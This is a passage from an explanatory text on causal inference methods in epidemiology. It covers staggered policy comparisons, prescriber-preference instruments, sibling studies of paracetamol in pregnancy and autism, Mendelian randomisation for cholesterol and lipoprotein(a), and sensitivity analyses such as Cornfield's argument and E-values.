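Adding more comparison regions doesn't help if something shifts all their trends together, such as a new national guideline that only the treated region had already adopted.

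Comparing regions that adopt a policy at different times can make a helpful policy look harmful. Suppose region A starts in 2020 and region B in 2021, and the policy lowers risk by 1 point in its first year and by 3 points from its second year on. Between 2020 and 2021, risk falls by 1 point in B and by another 2 points in A, which already had the policy. An analyst who uses A as the comparison for B will conclude that the policy raised risk by 1 point, although it lowered risk in both regions. Common regression methods include such comparisons without showing them. Newer methods avoid them by comparing each region only with regions that have not yet adopted the policy.

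### Doctors' habits

Two patients with the same condition may get different drugs because their doctors have different habits. Investigators can use a doctor's preference as an instrument, usually measuring it by what the doctor prescribed to recent patients. This removes confounding by indication if patients' risk is unrelated to which doctor they see, and if the doctors' care is otherwise the same.

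Investigators can compare the patients of high and low prescribers. If their ages and illnesses differ, sicker patients may be seeking out certain doctors. Even if the patients are similar, a doctor who readily prescribes a new heart drug may also be quicker to order tests or treat high cholesterol, which is the more common problem. Because a doctor's preference often changes prescribing only modestly, dividing the difference in outcomes by the change in uptake can turn a small difference in other care into a large error.

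The assumption that nobody does the opposite is also doubtful here, because a doctor who prescribes a drug often may still withhold it from frail patients who would get it from a colleague who prescribes it less. Suppose that 30% of patients would get the drug only from the frequent prescriber, and it lowers their risk by 4 percentage points, while 10% would get it only from the colleague, and it lowers theirs by 12. Compared with the colleague's patients, the frequent prescriber's patients have an average risk that is 1.2 points lower because of the first group and 1.2 points higher because of the second. The estimated effect is therefore zero, although the drug helps everybody who takes it.

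### Brothers and sisters

Sibling studies can compare children whose mother took a drug during one pregnancy but not the next. The children usually have much the same home, income and neighbourhood. They share only about half of the genes that vary between people, but their mother's genes are the same in both pregnancies, so her genes can't explain why she took the drug in only one.

Comparing siblings is a weaker natural experiment than a birthdate rule, because whatever led to drug exposure in only one pregnancy, such as a fever, may also affect the child. The design assumes that no such cause remains after adjustment, and that neither child's exposure or illness affects the other's. Investigators can partly test these assumptions by separately analysing families in which only the older child was exposed and those in which only the younger was, since a real effect of the drug should appear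 in both.

Only some families contribute to a sibling comparison. If a mother took the drug in both pregnancies or in neither, her children provide no comparison. A pair in which both children or neither child has the condition adds little or nothing. Suppose that in each of 300 pairs, exactly one child has autism and exactly one was exposed. If the child with autism is the exposed one in 150 pairs and the unexposed one in the other 150, there is no association between exposure and autism in these pairs.

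Associations often shrink in sibling comparisons. Lund and colleagues found that Norwegian mothers who reported more stress in pregnancy had children with more emotional and behavioural difficulties, but all the associations weakened substantially when they compared siblings. Stress after the birth predicted the difficulties about as well as stress before it, which also suggests confounding.

### Paracetamol in pregnancy and autism

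Whether taking paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism is a hard case for the sibling design, because critics of the design have specific reasons to distrust it here. Paracetamol (acetaminophen or Tylenol in the US) is the usual treatment for pain and fever in pregnancy, and about half of pregnant women take it. Prada, Ritz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the evidence on acetaminophen use and neurodevelopmental disorders*, cite two earlier meta-analyses of conventional studies. Both found that autism was about 19% more common in exposed children. For attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the figures were 34% and 26%.

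Women don't take painkillers at random, though. Infection and fever lead to paracetamol use and may themselves affect the developing brain. Genes may also influence both. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, a meta-analysis, describes a study in which mothers' odds of using the drug late in pregnancy were 11% higher for each standard deviation increase in their genetic risk of ADHD. Mothers at higher genetic risk would have more children with ADHD even if paracetamol had no effect.

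Ahlqvist, Sjöqvist and colleagues (2024), in *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism*, studied nearly 2.5 million children born in Sweden between 1995 and 2019. Midwives had asked the mothers about medicines during pregnancy. The table gives hazard ratios for children whose mothers used paracetamol, compared with those whose mothers did not.

| Diagnosis | Ordinary comparison | Between siblings |
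|---|---|---|
| Autism | 1.05 (1.02 to 1.08) | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) |
| ADHD | 1.07 (1.05 to 1.10) | 0.98 (0.94 to 1.02) |
| Intellectual disability | 1.05 (1.00 to 1.10) | 1.01 (0.92 to 1.10) |

The small associations in the ordinary comparison disappeared in the sibling comparison. Autism also did not become more common with heavier use, with sibling hazard ratios of 0.85 for low, 0.96 for medium and 0.88 for high average daily use. Ahlqvist and colleagues concluded that family characteristics may explain the original associations.

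### Did the Swedish records miss most of the users?

Prada and colleagues' most serious objection is that the records appear to miss most paracetamol users. Midwives asked about medicines in general, not about paracetamol by name, and only 7.5% of the mothers were recorded as users. Three other Swedish studies from the same period, using mothers' reports and biological samples, found that 56% to 63% had used it. If half the women took paracetamol, the records misclassify more than five out of six users as non-users.

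Unrecorded use biases a sibling comparison more than an ordinary one, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose paracetamol raised the risk of autism by 20%, half of all women took it during pregnancy, and the 7.5% recorded as users were typical of those who did. About 46% of the children recorded as unexposed would have been exposed, and the ordinary comparison would show a ratio of 1.10 instead of 1.20. A woman recorded as a user in one pregnancy probably took the drug in her others too. If 80% of the siblings recorded as unexposed had been exposed, the sibling comparison would show a ratio of only 1.03. The Swedish confidence interval for autism extends to 1.04, so on these assumptions the study could have missed a 20% increase.

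Two points partly answer this objection. *Paracetamol in Pregnancy* (Tunnicliffe, Cumpston and colleagues, 2026) notes that midwives collected the information prospectively, so a child's later diagnosis could not have affected the mother's recall. Women who took paracetamol every week were also probably more likely to mention it than women who took two tablets for a headache. If so, the study compared heavier users with a mixture of light users and non-users, and should have been more likely to detect harm from heavy use than the calculation implies. But the Swedish data cannot show how far this is true.

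### Carry-over and the choice of families

Another objection is that one pregnancy may influence the next. A mother whose first child has autism might avoid paracetamol when she is pregnant again. Autism in the older child would then be too common among families where only that child was exposed, and too rare among families where only the younger child was exposed. Both distortions would make the drug look harmful, so they can't explain why the Swedish association vanished. If exhaustion from caring for the first child instead led her to take more paracetamol, the bias would be reversed and could hide a real effect.

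In a study of 2.09 million births in Taiwan, published in March 2026, Pei-Chen Lee and colleagues found no overall association when they compared siblings, but the results differed when they separated families by which sibling was exposed. Epocrates' *Maternal acetaminophen study finds no consistent link to child neurodevelopment* (2026) reports a hazard ratio for autism of 1.75 (1.29 to 2.36) when only the older sibling was exposed and 0.74 (0.57 to 0.96) when only the younger was. For ADHD, the hazard ratios were 1.33 and 0.75.

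Paracetamol can't plausibly cause autism in older siblings and prevent it in younger ones. The carry-over just described doesn't fit well either, because it would push both ratios in the same direction. The pattern looks more like a difference between older and younger siblings that is unrelated to the drug, such as older children being more likely to get a diagnosis. If that difference multiplies risk by the same factor in both kinds of family, it cancels when the two ratios are multiplied together, and the square root of the product estimates the drug's effect. This gives 1.14 for autism, with an interval of about 0.93 to 1.39, and 1.00 for ADHD. The autism figure is compatible with no effect or a modest one. The overall sibling result hides the contradiction between the two ratios because it averages them.

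Sibling comparisons also leave out women who use paracetamol in every pregnancy, who may be the heaviest users. Small numbers can be a problem too. Gustavson, Ystrom and colleagues (2021), in *Acetaminophen use during pregnancy and offspring attention deficit hyperactivity disorder*, found that an association with long-term use disappeared when they compared Norwegian siblings, but Prada and colleagues point out that only 34 pairs differed in long-term exposure. An earlier analysis of the same cohort had 134 such pairs and still found poorer development in the exposed child, though it measured a different outcome, using continuous scores for development. Small numbers are much less of a concern in the Swedish sibling analysis, where Tunnicliffe and colleagues count more than 31,000 participants.

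Prada and colleagues also argue that sibling comparisons may remove part of a real effect if paracetamol acts through biological processes that siblings share, such as oxidative stress. Tunnicliffe and colleagues answer that this depends on a causal pathway nobody has established. The pathway would also have to be unusual, because siblings would share a change that paracetamol causes in one pregnancy only if the change lasted until the other pregnancy.

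### A review that reached the opposite judgement

Prada and colleagues reviewed 46 studies in August 2025 and found strong evidence of an association. They counted 27 studies that found a positive association, nine that found no association and four in which exposed children did better. They also reported that higher-quality studies were more likely to find harm. They advised women to use paracetamol cautiously and for limited periods, under medical guidance.

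Their conclusion depends heavily on how they scored quality. For autism, they gave the ordinary Swedish analysis a 1 for confounding, the best mark on a four-point scale, and gave the sibling analysis of the same population a 3. They reasoned, correctly, that comparing siblings removes the confounders they share but leaves the comparison more exposed to those they don't. But it is hard to see why the ordinary analysis deserved the best mark when its association disappeared once the investigators accounted for family.

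They also described their approach as triangulation, combining cohorts, studies that measured the drug in blood or other samples, and laboratory experiments. Measuring paracetamol in umbilical cord blood avoids faulty memories, but it mostly reflects use around the birth because the body clears the drug within about a day. It also doesn't remove confounding by the mother's genes or the infection she was treating, so the human studies shared their most worrying bias. Sibling studies were the main line of evidence that dealt with this bias differently, and the largest of them disagreed.

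Tunnicliffe and colleagues add that the review had no published protocol and averaged its bias scores, so good scores elsewhere could mask a serious flaw. Counting significant results also gives a study of a few hundred children the same weight as one of 2.5 million. The senior author declared that he had been an expert witness in litigation over paracetamol, but the review did not explain how the team managed this conflict.

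On 22 September 2025 President Trump advised pregnant women not to take paracetamol, citing a risk of autism. The FDA began changing the drug's label and wrote to doctors about a possible link, but it was much more guarded than the president. It acknowledged that "a causal relationship has not been established" and that some studies had contrary findings. It also warned that high fevers can endanger the child, and that aspirin and ibuprofen have well-documented harms in pregnancy. Precaution is a reasonable argument for avoiding a drug with no benefit, but the alternatives to paracetamol carry their own risks.

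### The evidence since then

In November 2025 an umbrella review, which assesses earlier reviews, found no clear link between acetaminophen use in pregnancy and autism or ADHD. The review rated most of the evidence as low or critically low in quality, according to Contemporary OB/GYN (2025). Sibling studies from several countries have since appeared. The Hong Kong study, published in mid-2026, examined 124,333 children for autism and 97,285 for ADHD and found no increased risk of either, according to CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy doesn’t increase risk of child’s autism or ADHD*. Gotkine and Sohrabi (2026), in *Study Reveals No Link Between Prenatal Acetaminophen and Autism or ADHD*, report that the ordinary, non-sibling comparison did show associations. Use before pregnancy showed associations too, which makes the drug itself an unlikely explanation. CIDRAP also mentions a nationwide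 Danish study that found no association with autism.

*The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen* (Dolan, October 2026) describes another review in which the apparent risk shrank once the reviewers set aside weaker studies, the reverse of what Prada and colleagues found. Readers who care most about measuring the dose will rank the studies differently from those who care most about family confounding, and their conclusions will depend largely on that ranking.

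Family confounding is the better-supported explanation, because the associations have disappeared when siblings were compared in countries with different health systems and prescribing patterns. A large effect of ordinary use now looks very unlikely. However, the replications are less independent than they appear. The Taiwan and Hong Kong studies relied on prescriptions, and women can buy paracetamol without one, so these studies probably counted many users as unexposed, as the Swedish study did. All three studies could have missed a small effect, or one confined to prolonged heavy use.

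The president's announcement has also created a natural experiment. CIDRAP cites two papers showing that fewer pregnant women took paracetamol afterwards, so researchers could in principle compare children born before and after it, though the difference would probably be tiny. If use fell from 50% to 40%, and the drug raised a child's risk of autism from 3.0% to 3.3%, the drop in use would prevent three cases in every 10,000 births, which ordinary changes in diagnosis could easily hide. The third condition for an instrument would also be doubtful, because some women will have left fevers untreated or switched to ibuprofen, and some parents who remember taking Tylenol will be quicker to have a child assessed.

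## Genetic variants as natural experiments

Inheritance is also a natural experiment. A parent has two copies of most genes and passes one at random to each child. In Mendelian randomisation, researchers use inherited variants as instruments for an exposure such as blood cholesterol. If people with a cholesterol-raising variant have more heart attacks, cholesterol is a likely cause. Heart disease can't change the genes a person was born with, and wealth and habits mostly have little connection to the variants people carry.

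The lottery is strictly fair only between children of the same parents. Most studies compare unrelated people, for whom it is an approximation.

### From a genome-wide study to an estimate

Researchers usually find their instruments in a genome-wide association study, which tests a very large number of variants for association with the exposure. Testing so many variants would produce thousands of false positives at the usual significance level, so researchers conventionally accept only variants with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. They then typically keep one variant from each region of the genome, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together.

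A second study, often of different people, shows how each variant relates to the disease. Published summary results are enough for this, which makes such analyses easy to mass-produce. For variant j, let γⱼ be its effect on the exposure and Γⱼ its effect on the disease, as a log odds ratio. The estimated effect of the exposure is the Wald ratio from the previous section:

βⱼ = Γⱼ ÷ γⱼ

*Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) reports figures for variants that affect LDL cholesterol. Each copy of one variant near the LDLR gene raises LDL by 0.23 mmol/L and is associated with 23% higher odds of a heart attack. Dividing the log odds ratio by the change in LDL gives ln 1.23 ÷ 0.23 = 0.90, so a 1 mmol/L increase in LDL multiplies the odds by e^0.90, or 2.46. The table also shows the result for a variant near HMGCR. The intervals do not include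 the small uncertainty in the variants' effects on LDL.

| Gene | Rise in LDL per copy | Rise in odds of heart attack per copy | Odds ratio per 1 mmol/L of LDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDLR | 0.23 mmol/L | 23% | 2.46 (1.98 to 3.13) |
| HMGCR | 0.06 mmol/L | 4% | 1.92 (1.18 to 3.09) |

Researchers pool the ratios as in a meta-analysis, by taking an average weighted by precision, where each variant's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. LDLR gets about four fifths of the weight here, and the pooled odds ratio is 2.35. This average is reliable only if every variant is a valid instrument or the errors cancel out.

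### Ancestry and family

Population stratification is confounding by ancestry. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a harmless variant is present in 40% of the first and 10% of the second. Because of diet, heart disease affects 10% of the first group and 5% of the second. Across both groups, 9% of carriers have heart disease, compared with 7% of non-carriers. Researchers reduce this problem by studying people of one ancestry and adjusting for broad genetic patterns that reflect ancestry. Studying people of one ancestry limits whom the results apply to. For example, most participants in the pregnancy studies described in *Cohort profile* (McBride, Clayton and colleagues, 2026) have European ancestry.

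Parents shape their children's environment as well as passing on genes. If a variant makes people eat more, a child who carries it probably has a parent who carries it too and who may serve larger meals. Partners also tend to resemble each other, which can link variants that would otherwise be unrelated.

These problems are worst in studies of how a mother's exposure affects her child. A mother's weight-related variants may affect her child's weight simply because the child inherits half of them. Lawlor, Richmond and colleagues (2017), in *Using Mendelian randomization to determine causal effects of maternal pregnancy (intrauterine) exposures*, recommend adjusting for the child's genes. But this can create a false link between the mother's genes and the father's. If the mother has two copies of a weight-raising variant and the child has only one, the father must carry at least one copy of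 the other version. Another option is to study the variants the mother did not pass on, which can't affect the child through the child's own genes.

Within-family designs avoid most of these problems by comparing siblings, whose genetic differences result from random inheritance of their parents' variants. They assume that one sibling's genes don't affect the other's exposure or health. They also need far more participants, because siblings differ less genetically than unrelated people do. They don't remove the bias that arises when a variant also affects the disease other than through the exposure, because a sibling who inherits the variant inherits all of its effects.

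### Weak instruments

Many variants barely change the exposure. Carriers and non-carriers in any sample also differ slightly by chance in wealth, diet and other confounders, and when a variant's effect is weak, these differences can account for much of the apparent change in exposure. This biases the estimate towards the confounded association if the exposure and disease data come from the same people, and towards no effect if they come from different people.

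Using more variants makes the combined instrument stronger but also includes more invalid ones. Bowden, Davey Smith and colleagues (2016), in *Consistent Estimation in Mendelian Randomization with Some Invalid Instruments*, give an example from earlier research on HDL cholesterol. A broad set of variants explained 3.8% of the variation in HDL. After the researchers dropped variants that might also act through other blood fats, the rest explained only 0.3%.

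### Variants that act by another pathway

Horizontal pleiotropy occurs when a variant affects the disease by a route that bypasses the exposure. One variant in Voight and colleagues' data raises HDL by 0.05 mmol/L and is associated with 10% lower odds of a heart attack. The same variant also lowers LDL and triglycerides, another blood fat, and either change could explain the lower odds. A ratio estimate that attributed the whole association to HDL would imply that 1 mmol/L more HDL cuts the odds by 88%.

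If αⱼ is the variant's effect by other routes and β is the true effect of the exposure, the ratio gives

βⱼ = β + αⱼ ÷ γⱼ

*Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments* (Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess, 2015) introduced MR-Egger, a method that can correct this error even if every variant is invalid. The analyst plots each variant's effect on the disease against its effect on the exposure and fits a straight line. Simple pooling forces the line through the origin, because a variant that doesn't change the exposure shouldn't change the disease. MR-Egger lets the line cross the vertical axis elsewhere. The intercept estimates the variants' average effect on the disease through routes other than the exposure, and the slope estimates the effect of the exposure itself.

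This works only if the variants' effects on the outcome by other routes are unrelated to their effects on the exposure. In the invented example below, the exposure's true effect on the outcome is 0.1 per unit. In the first case, every variant also adds 0.3 to the outcome by another route. In the second, each variant adds 0.3 by the other route for every unit by which it raises the exposure.

| Effect on exposure | Effect on disease, fixed addition | Ratio | Effect on disease, proportional addition | Ratio |
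|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.40 |

In the first case the ratios differ, and MR-Egger gives an intercept of 0.3 and the correct slope of 0.1. In the second case the ratios are identical, the line passes through zero, and every method gives 0.4, so these data would show no sign of a problem.

The second case could easily arise in practice. Suppose body fat raises both a blood marker of inflammation and the risk of heart disease, and the marker itself is harmless. Variants that increase body fat will raise the marker and the risk in proportion. If researchers use these variants as instruments for the marker, the results will consistently but wrongly indicate that the marker causes heart disease.

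The weighted median gives more weight to precise ratios and takes the middle one instead of the average. With enough data, all valid variants give the same ratio, so the middle one is correct if more than half of the weight comes from valid variants. The other variants can be invalid for any reason, but the method fails if most of the weight comes from variants that share a pathway. Mode-based methods use the largest cluster of similar ratios, so they fail if that cluster comes from invalid variants.

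For their 2016 paper, Bowden and colleagues simulated studies of 25 variants in which the exposure had no effect and each variant had a 30% chance of being invalid. The table shows how often each method wrongly found an effect in simulations with 20,000 participants. The rate should be 5%.

| How the invalid variants act | Simple pooling | Weighted median | MR-Egger |
|---|---|---|---|
| By separate routes, unrelated to strength | 70% | 25% | 6% |
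| Through one shared confounder | 94% | 84% | 87% |

MR-Egger's 6% is not strong evidence in its favor, because the method also detected an effect only 6% of the time when the simulated exposure had a modest one. Its result can also depend on which of a variant's two versions the analyst counts, a choice that seems trivial, as Lin, Pan and Pan (2022) discuss in *A practical problem with Egger regression in Mendelian randomization*. Agreement between these methods is useful evidence against separate side effects, but much weaker evidence against a shared pathway.

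### LDL and HDL cholesterol

Many cohort studies found that people with high LDL have more heart attacks and people with high HDL have fewer. Both associations had a plausible mechanism, since LDL deposits cholesterol in artery walls and HDL can carry it away. Voight and colleagues used genetic variants to test whether the associations were causal. Among the main blood fats, 13 of the variants were associated only with LDL and 14 only with HDL. The table gives odds ratios for a heart attack per standard deviation increase in LDL or HDL.

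| Exposure | Cohorts | Genetic score |
|---|---|---|
| Higher LDL | 1.54 (1.45 to 1.63) | 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69) |
| Higher HDL | 0.62 (0.58 to 0.66) | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26) |

The larger genetic estimate for LDL is consistent with lifelong exposure. For HDL, the interval around the genetic estimate excludes a benefit as large as the one seen in cohorts, but not a smaller one.

Voight and colleagues also studied a variant in the LIPG gene, which about 2.6% of people carry. It raises HDL by 0.14 mmol/L without detectably changing other risk factors. If the link between higher HDL and lower heart attack risk in cohort studies were causal, carriers should have had 13% lower odds of a heart attack. Among 20,913 people who had had heart attacks and 95,407 who had not, the odds ratio was 0.99 (0.88 to 1.11).

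Trials of HDL-raising drugs gave similar results. In AIM-HIGH, adding niacin to a statin raised HDL and lowered triglycerides but did not reduce cardiovascular events. *CANHEART*, a commentary on HDL, reports that niacin and drugs that block the protein CETP consistently failed in several large trials. Researchers now see CETP blockers mainly as a way to lower LDL in patients who can't reach their target (Buzby, 2025, *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL*).

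Some genetic results that seem to favour HDL may instead reflect lower LDL. A common CETP variant raises HDL by 0.10 mmol/L and is associated with 4% lower odds of a heart attack (0% to 7%), but it also lowers LDL by 0.03 mmol/L. By the pooled estimate of 2.35 calculated above, the LDL reduction alone would lower the odds by about 2.5%, which is well within the interval.

A larger analysis shows how much the choice of method matters. Bowden and colleagues applied several methods to data on 185 variants associated with blood fats. These are their odds ratios for coronary disease per standard deviation of each blood fat, using all variants strongly associated with that fat.

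| Method | Higher LDL | Higher HDL |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling | 1.62 (1.44 to 1.82) | 0.78 (0.68 to 0.89) |
| Weighted median | 1.58 (1.39 to 1.80) | 0.93 (0.81 to 1.07) |
| MR-Egger | 1.85 (1.51 to 2.27) | 0.99 (0.79 to 1.24) |

The LDL result holds under every method, but HDL appears beneficial only under simple pooling. However, Burgess, Freitag and colleagues (2014) estimated the effects of LDL, HDL and triglycerides together in *Using Multivariable Mendelian Randomization to Disentangle the Causal Effects of Lipid Fractions*, and concluded that HDL may protect the heart. The multivariable method accounts for pleiotropy through the other two lipid fractions, but not through anything left out of the model.

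*HDL Is Not Dead Yet*, a review, describes a rare variant that raises both HDL and the risk of coronary disease, which is hard to reconcile with a simple protective effect. The drug trials and the LIPG result have different weaknesses, but both suggest that raising the total amount of HDL cholesterol does little or nothing to prevent heart attacks. Some kinds of HDL particle may still be protective.

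*Low-density lipoproteins cause atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease* (2017), a consensus statement from the European Atherosclerosis Society, concluded that clinical and genetic evidence "unequivocally establishes" that LDL causes the disease. Trials have continued to support this. 2 Minute Medicine (November 2026), in *Inclisiran reduced major adverse cardiovascular events in topline phase 3 ORION-4 results*, described a trial in people who already had cardiovascular disease. The drug inclisiran, which lowers LDL by a different mechanism from statins, made further cardiovascular events less common.

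### When a gene and a drug share a pathway

HMGCR is the gene for the enzyme that statins block, so a statin trial and a study of HMGCR variants can share the error described earlier, in which protection due to changes in other blood fats is attributed to LDL. If those changes accounted for half of the protection, the estimates from both studies would be twice the true effect of LDL. Lawlor and colleagues noted in 2017 that statins appear to alter many other fats, but that nobody knew whether this affected heart disease.

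The LDLR variant provides a better check because it acts through the receptor that removes LDL from the blood. Its odds ratio of 2.46 per 1 mmol/L is compatible with the 1.92 for HMGCR, as expected if LDL itself were responsible. The inclisiran result is useful for the same reason.

A statin trial and an HMGCR study are still independent in other ways, because differences in ancestry can't bias a properly randomised trial and patients who stop taking their tablets can't bias a genetic study. The shared pathway also stops being a problem if researchers ask a different question, such as whether blocking the enzyme prevents heart attacks. The changes in other fats are then part of the effect they want to measure, and HMGCR variants are a suitable instrument. This approach, called drug-target Mendelian randomisation, can help predict a drug's benefits and some of its side effects, but not those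 caused by its action elsewhere in the body.

### A lifetime of exposure and a drug begun late

A drug started in middle or old age may do much less than a genetic estimate implies if damage builds up over decades, and it may do nothing if only childhood exposure matters.

Lipoprotein(a), a particle similar to LDL, may be an example. In Voight and colleagues' data, each copy of one variant that raises it was associated with 72% higher odds of a heart attack, and geneticists had long regarded the particle as a cause of heart disease. Lp(a)HORIZON, the first large trial of a drug designed to lower it, reported results in November 2026. The trial enrolled 8,323 patients with high lipoprotein(a) and established cardiovascular disease (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*). The drug, pelacarsen, lowered lipoprotein(a) by an average of 78% but did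 not significantly reduce a combined measure of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and urgent coronary procedures (American Heart Association, 2026, *Lp(a) HORIZON trial*).

Treatment may have come too late, after lipoprotein(a) had damaged the arteries. The variants may also affect the heart in some other way, or the drug may have an unknown harmful effect that offsets its benefit. A trial in younger people without heart disease could test the first explanation. For now, the result is strong evidence against a large benefit from pelacarsen in patients like these, but weaker evidence that lifelong high lipoprotein(a) is harmless.

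### Genetic support and the success of new drugs

Only about 10% of drug programmes that reach human trials end in approval. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, assembled 29,476 pairs of a drug's target and a disease the drug was meant to treat. They counted a pair as having genetic support if researchers had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar trait. Among pairs that reached human trials, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to end in an approved drug as those without it. The ratio was 3.7 when the support came from a catalogue of inherited disorders, most of them caused by a single gene.

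The size of this advantage depends on which trials researchers count. In *ct-validation*, Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026) obtained 2.63 with the same trial data and 2.92 with a carefully curated public source. When they combined several public sources, the figure fell to between 1.5 and 1.6. Part of the fall is arithmetic, because 36% of pairs in the combined data counted as approved, compared with 14% before, and a higher approval rate limits how large the ratio can be.

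Even if genetic support makes a drug programme 2.6 times as likely to succeed, most programmes with that support still fail. If 9% succeed without it, about 23% would succeed with it. Pelacarsen had genetic support, and its first large trial failed.

Genetic support in these studies is also much weaker evidence than a sound Mendelian randomisation result. Minikel and colleagues did not check whether the genetic evidence suggested blocking the target or boosting it. They found that most of the support emerged only after the drug programme had begun, so the figures don't show how well companies would do if they chose targets using genetic evidence. Most genetic associations never lead to a drug. Of the 217 genes that genome-wide studies had linked to type 2 diabetes before 2020, only one was the target of an approved drug that lacked support from single-gene disorders. Later studies added another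 645 genes, two of which were targets of approved drugs.

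## Sensitivity analyses and negative controls

For many exposures, no birthdate cutoff, sibling comparison or genetic variant is available to serve as a natural experiment. An investigator may then have only an adjusted association and a suspicion that an unmeasured factor explains it.

Researchers use the term "sensitivity analysis" for two exercises. In one, the analyst changes modelling choices, such as which variables to adjust for, and checks whether the result changes. In the other, the analyst supposes that a bias exists and calculates how strong it would have to be to explain the result. Changing the model can show that a result depends on an arbitrary choice, but it can't address a confounder that is missing from the data. The bias calculation can, and it goes back to an argument about smoking.

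### Cornfield's argument

By the late 1950s, studies had found that smokers died of lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. The statistician R. A. Fisher defended a rival explanation, that a gene influenced both smoking and cancer. He argued in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959) that the rise in lung cancer over time need not have the same cause as the difference between smokers and non-smokers.

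Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959), in *Smoking and lung cancer*, answered by working out how powerful such a hidden factor would have to be. Suppose that smoking does nothing, that a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers carry the gene, and that the gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by g. The risk ratio for smokers compared with non-smokers is then

[1 + (g − 1)p₁] ÷ [1 + (g − 1)p₀]

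However large g is, this can't exceed p₁ ÷ p₀. To explain a ninefold difference, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers carry it, at least 90% of smokers must. If 12% of non-smokers carry it, it can't explain the difference, because 108% of smokers would need to carry it. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, notes that heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, which makes the requirement even harder to meet. Nobody had found or suggested a factor like this.

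Cornfield and colleagues also tested Joseph Berkson's argument that the studies might have enrolled unusually healthy non-smokers. If they had, the gap in death rates should have narrowed as the studies went on and the effect of the initial selection wore off. Instead, the association was stronger in the later years.

Fisher was partly right that smoking and lung cancer share a genetic cause. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, describe variants on chromosome 15 that affect smoking and also affect lung cancer directly. At a given level of smoking, people with two copies have 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer of people with none (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.2). Even if every smoker had two copies and no non-smoker had any, the variants' direct effect would produce an odds ratio of only about 1.7 between smokers and non-smokers. *Challenges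 in Statistics* (2025) calls Cornfield's analysis the first, and arguably the most successful, application of sensitivity analysis.

### The bounding factor and the E-value

Cornfield's limit allows the gene to have an unlimited effect on cancer. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a tighter limit that uses both of the confounder's associations. Let RR_EU be how many times as common the confounder is among exposed people as among unexposed people, and let RR_UD be how many times it multiplies the risk of the outcome. (For a confounder with several levels, each is the largest such ratio.) Confounding can then inflate the observed risk ratio by at most the bounding factor:

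B = (RR_EU × RR_UD) ÷ (RR_EU + RR_UD − 1)

In the invented drug example from the first section, severe disease was four times as common among treated patients (80% against 20%) and multiplied the risk of death by eight. The bounding factor is 32 ÷ 11, or 2.91. Dividing the crude risk ratio of 2.20 by 2.91 gives a lower limit of 0.76 for the true ratio, which was 0.80.

Usually nobody knows the two associations, so investigators turn the question round and ask what it would take to explain the result away. If both associations have the same strength x, the bounding factor is x² ÷ (2x − 1). Setting this equal to the observed risk ratio (RR) and solving for x gives the E-value:

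E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 1.5, this is 1.5 + √0.75, or 2.37. A confounder that was 2.37 times as common among exposed people and multiplied risk by 2.37 could just explain the whole association. Other combinations would do so too:

| Times as common among exposed people | Least multiplication of risk needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | No finite effect is enough |
| 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 |
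| 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 5.0 | 1.7 |

Investigators should apply the same formula to the confidence limit nearer to no effect. If the interval around 1.5 runs from 1.1 to 2.05, the lower limit gives 1.1 + √0.11, or 1.43. A much weaker confounder could therefore make the result compatible with no effect. If the interval already includes 1, the E-value for the limit is 1, because no confounding is needed.

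For a protective effect, the analyst first inverts the ratio, so 0.67 becomes 1.5. If 15% or more of people have the outcome, the *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of an odds ratio before calculating the E-value. An odds ratio of 2.25 then gives an E-value of 2.37 instead of 3.93.

Ding and VanderWeele's "Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions" shows how strong a confounder must be to explain a result. That calculation needs no assumptions, but concluding that no confounder is that strong requires knowledge of the subject. The conclusion is easy to reach for smoking, where one large study found a risk ratio of 10.73 with a lower confidence limit of 8.02, giving E-values of 20.95 and 15.52.

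### Why a large E-value can be false comfort

An E-value depends only on the risk ratio, so it contains no information about which confounders the investigators measured. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) object that it therefore adds nothing to the estimate, in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*.

The vitamin E studies described earlier show how an E-value can give false reassurance. Trials found no benefit, although the relative risk of 0.66 among nurses has an E-value of 2.40 and its upper confidence limit of 0.87 has one of 1.56. A reader might doubt that any single confounder was that strong, but many weaker ones can act together. Four unrelated confounders, each 1.5 times as common among exposed people and each raising risk by half, could together explain a risk ratio of 1.5. The formula is still correct in that case, but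 the E-value describes the four combined, which is much harder to picture.

Zhang and Small also discuss a 1976 report by Ewan Cameron and Linus Pauling, in which 100 patients with terminal cancer who took vitamin C lived about 210 days on average, compared with about 50 days for 1,000 similar patients who did not. To explain this gap, even at the lower confidence limit, an unmeasured difference between the groups would have had to add 100 days of life. A difference that large was possible because doctors seem to have judged the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier in the disease. Randomised trials later found no effect.

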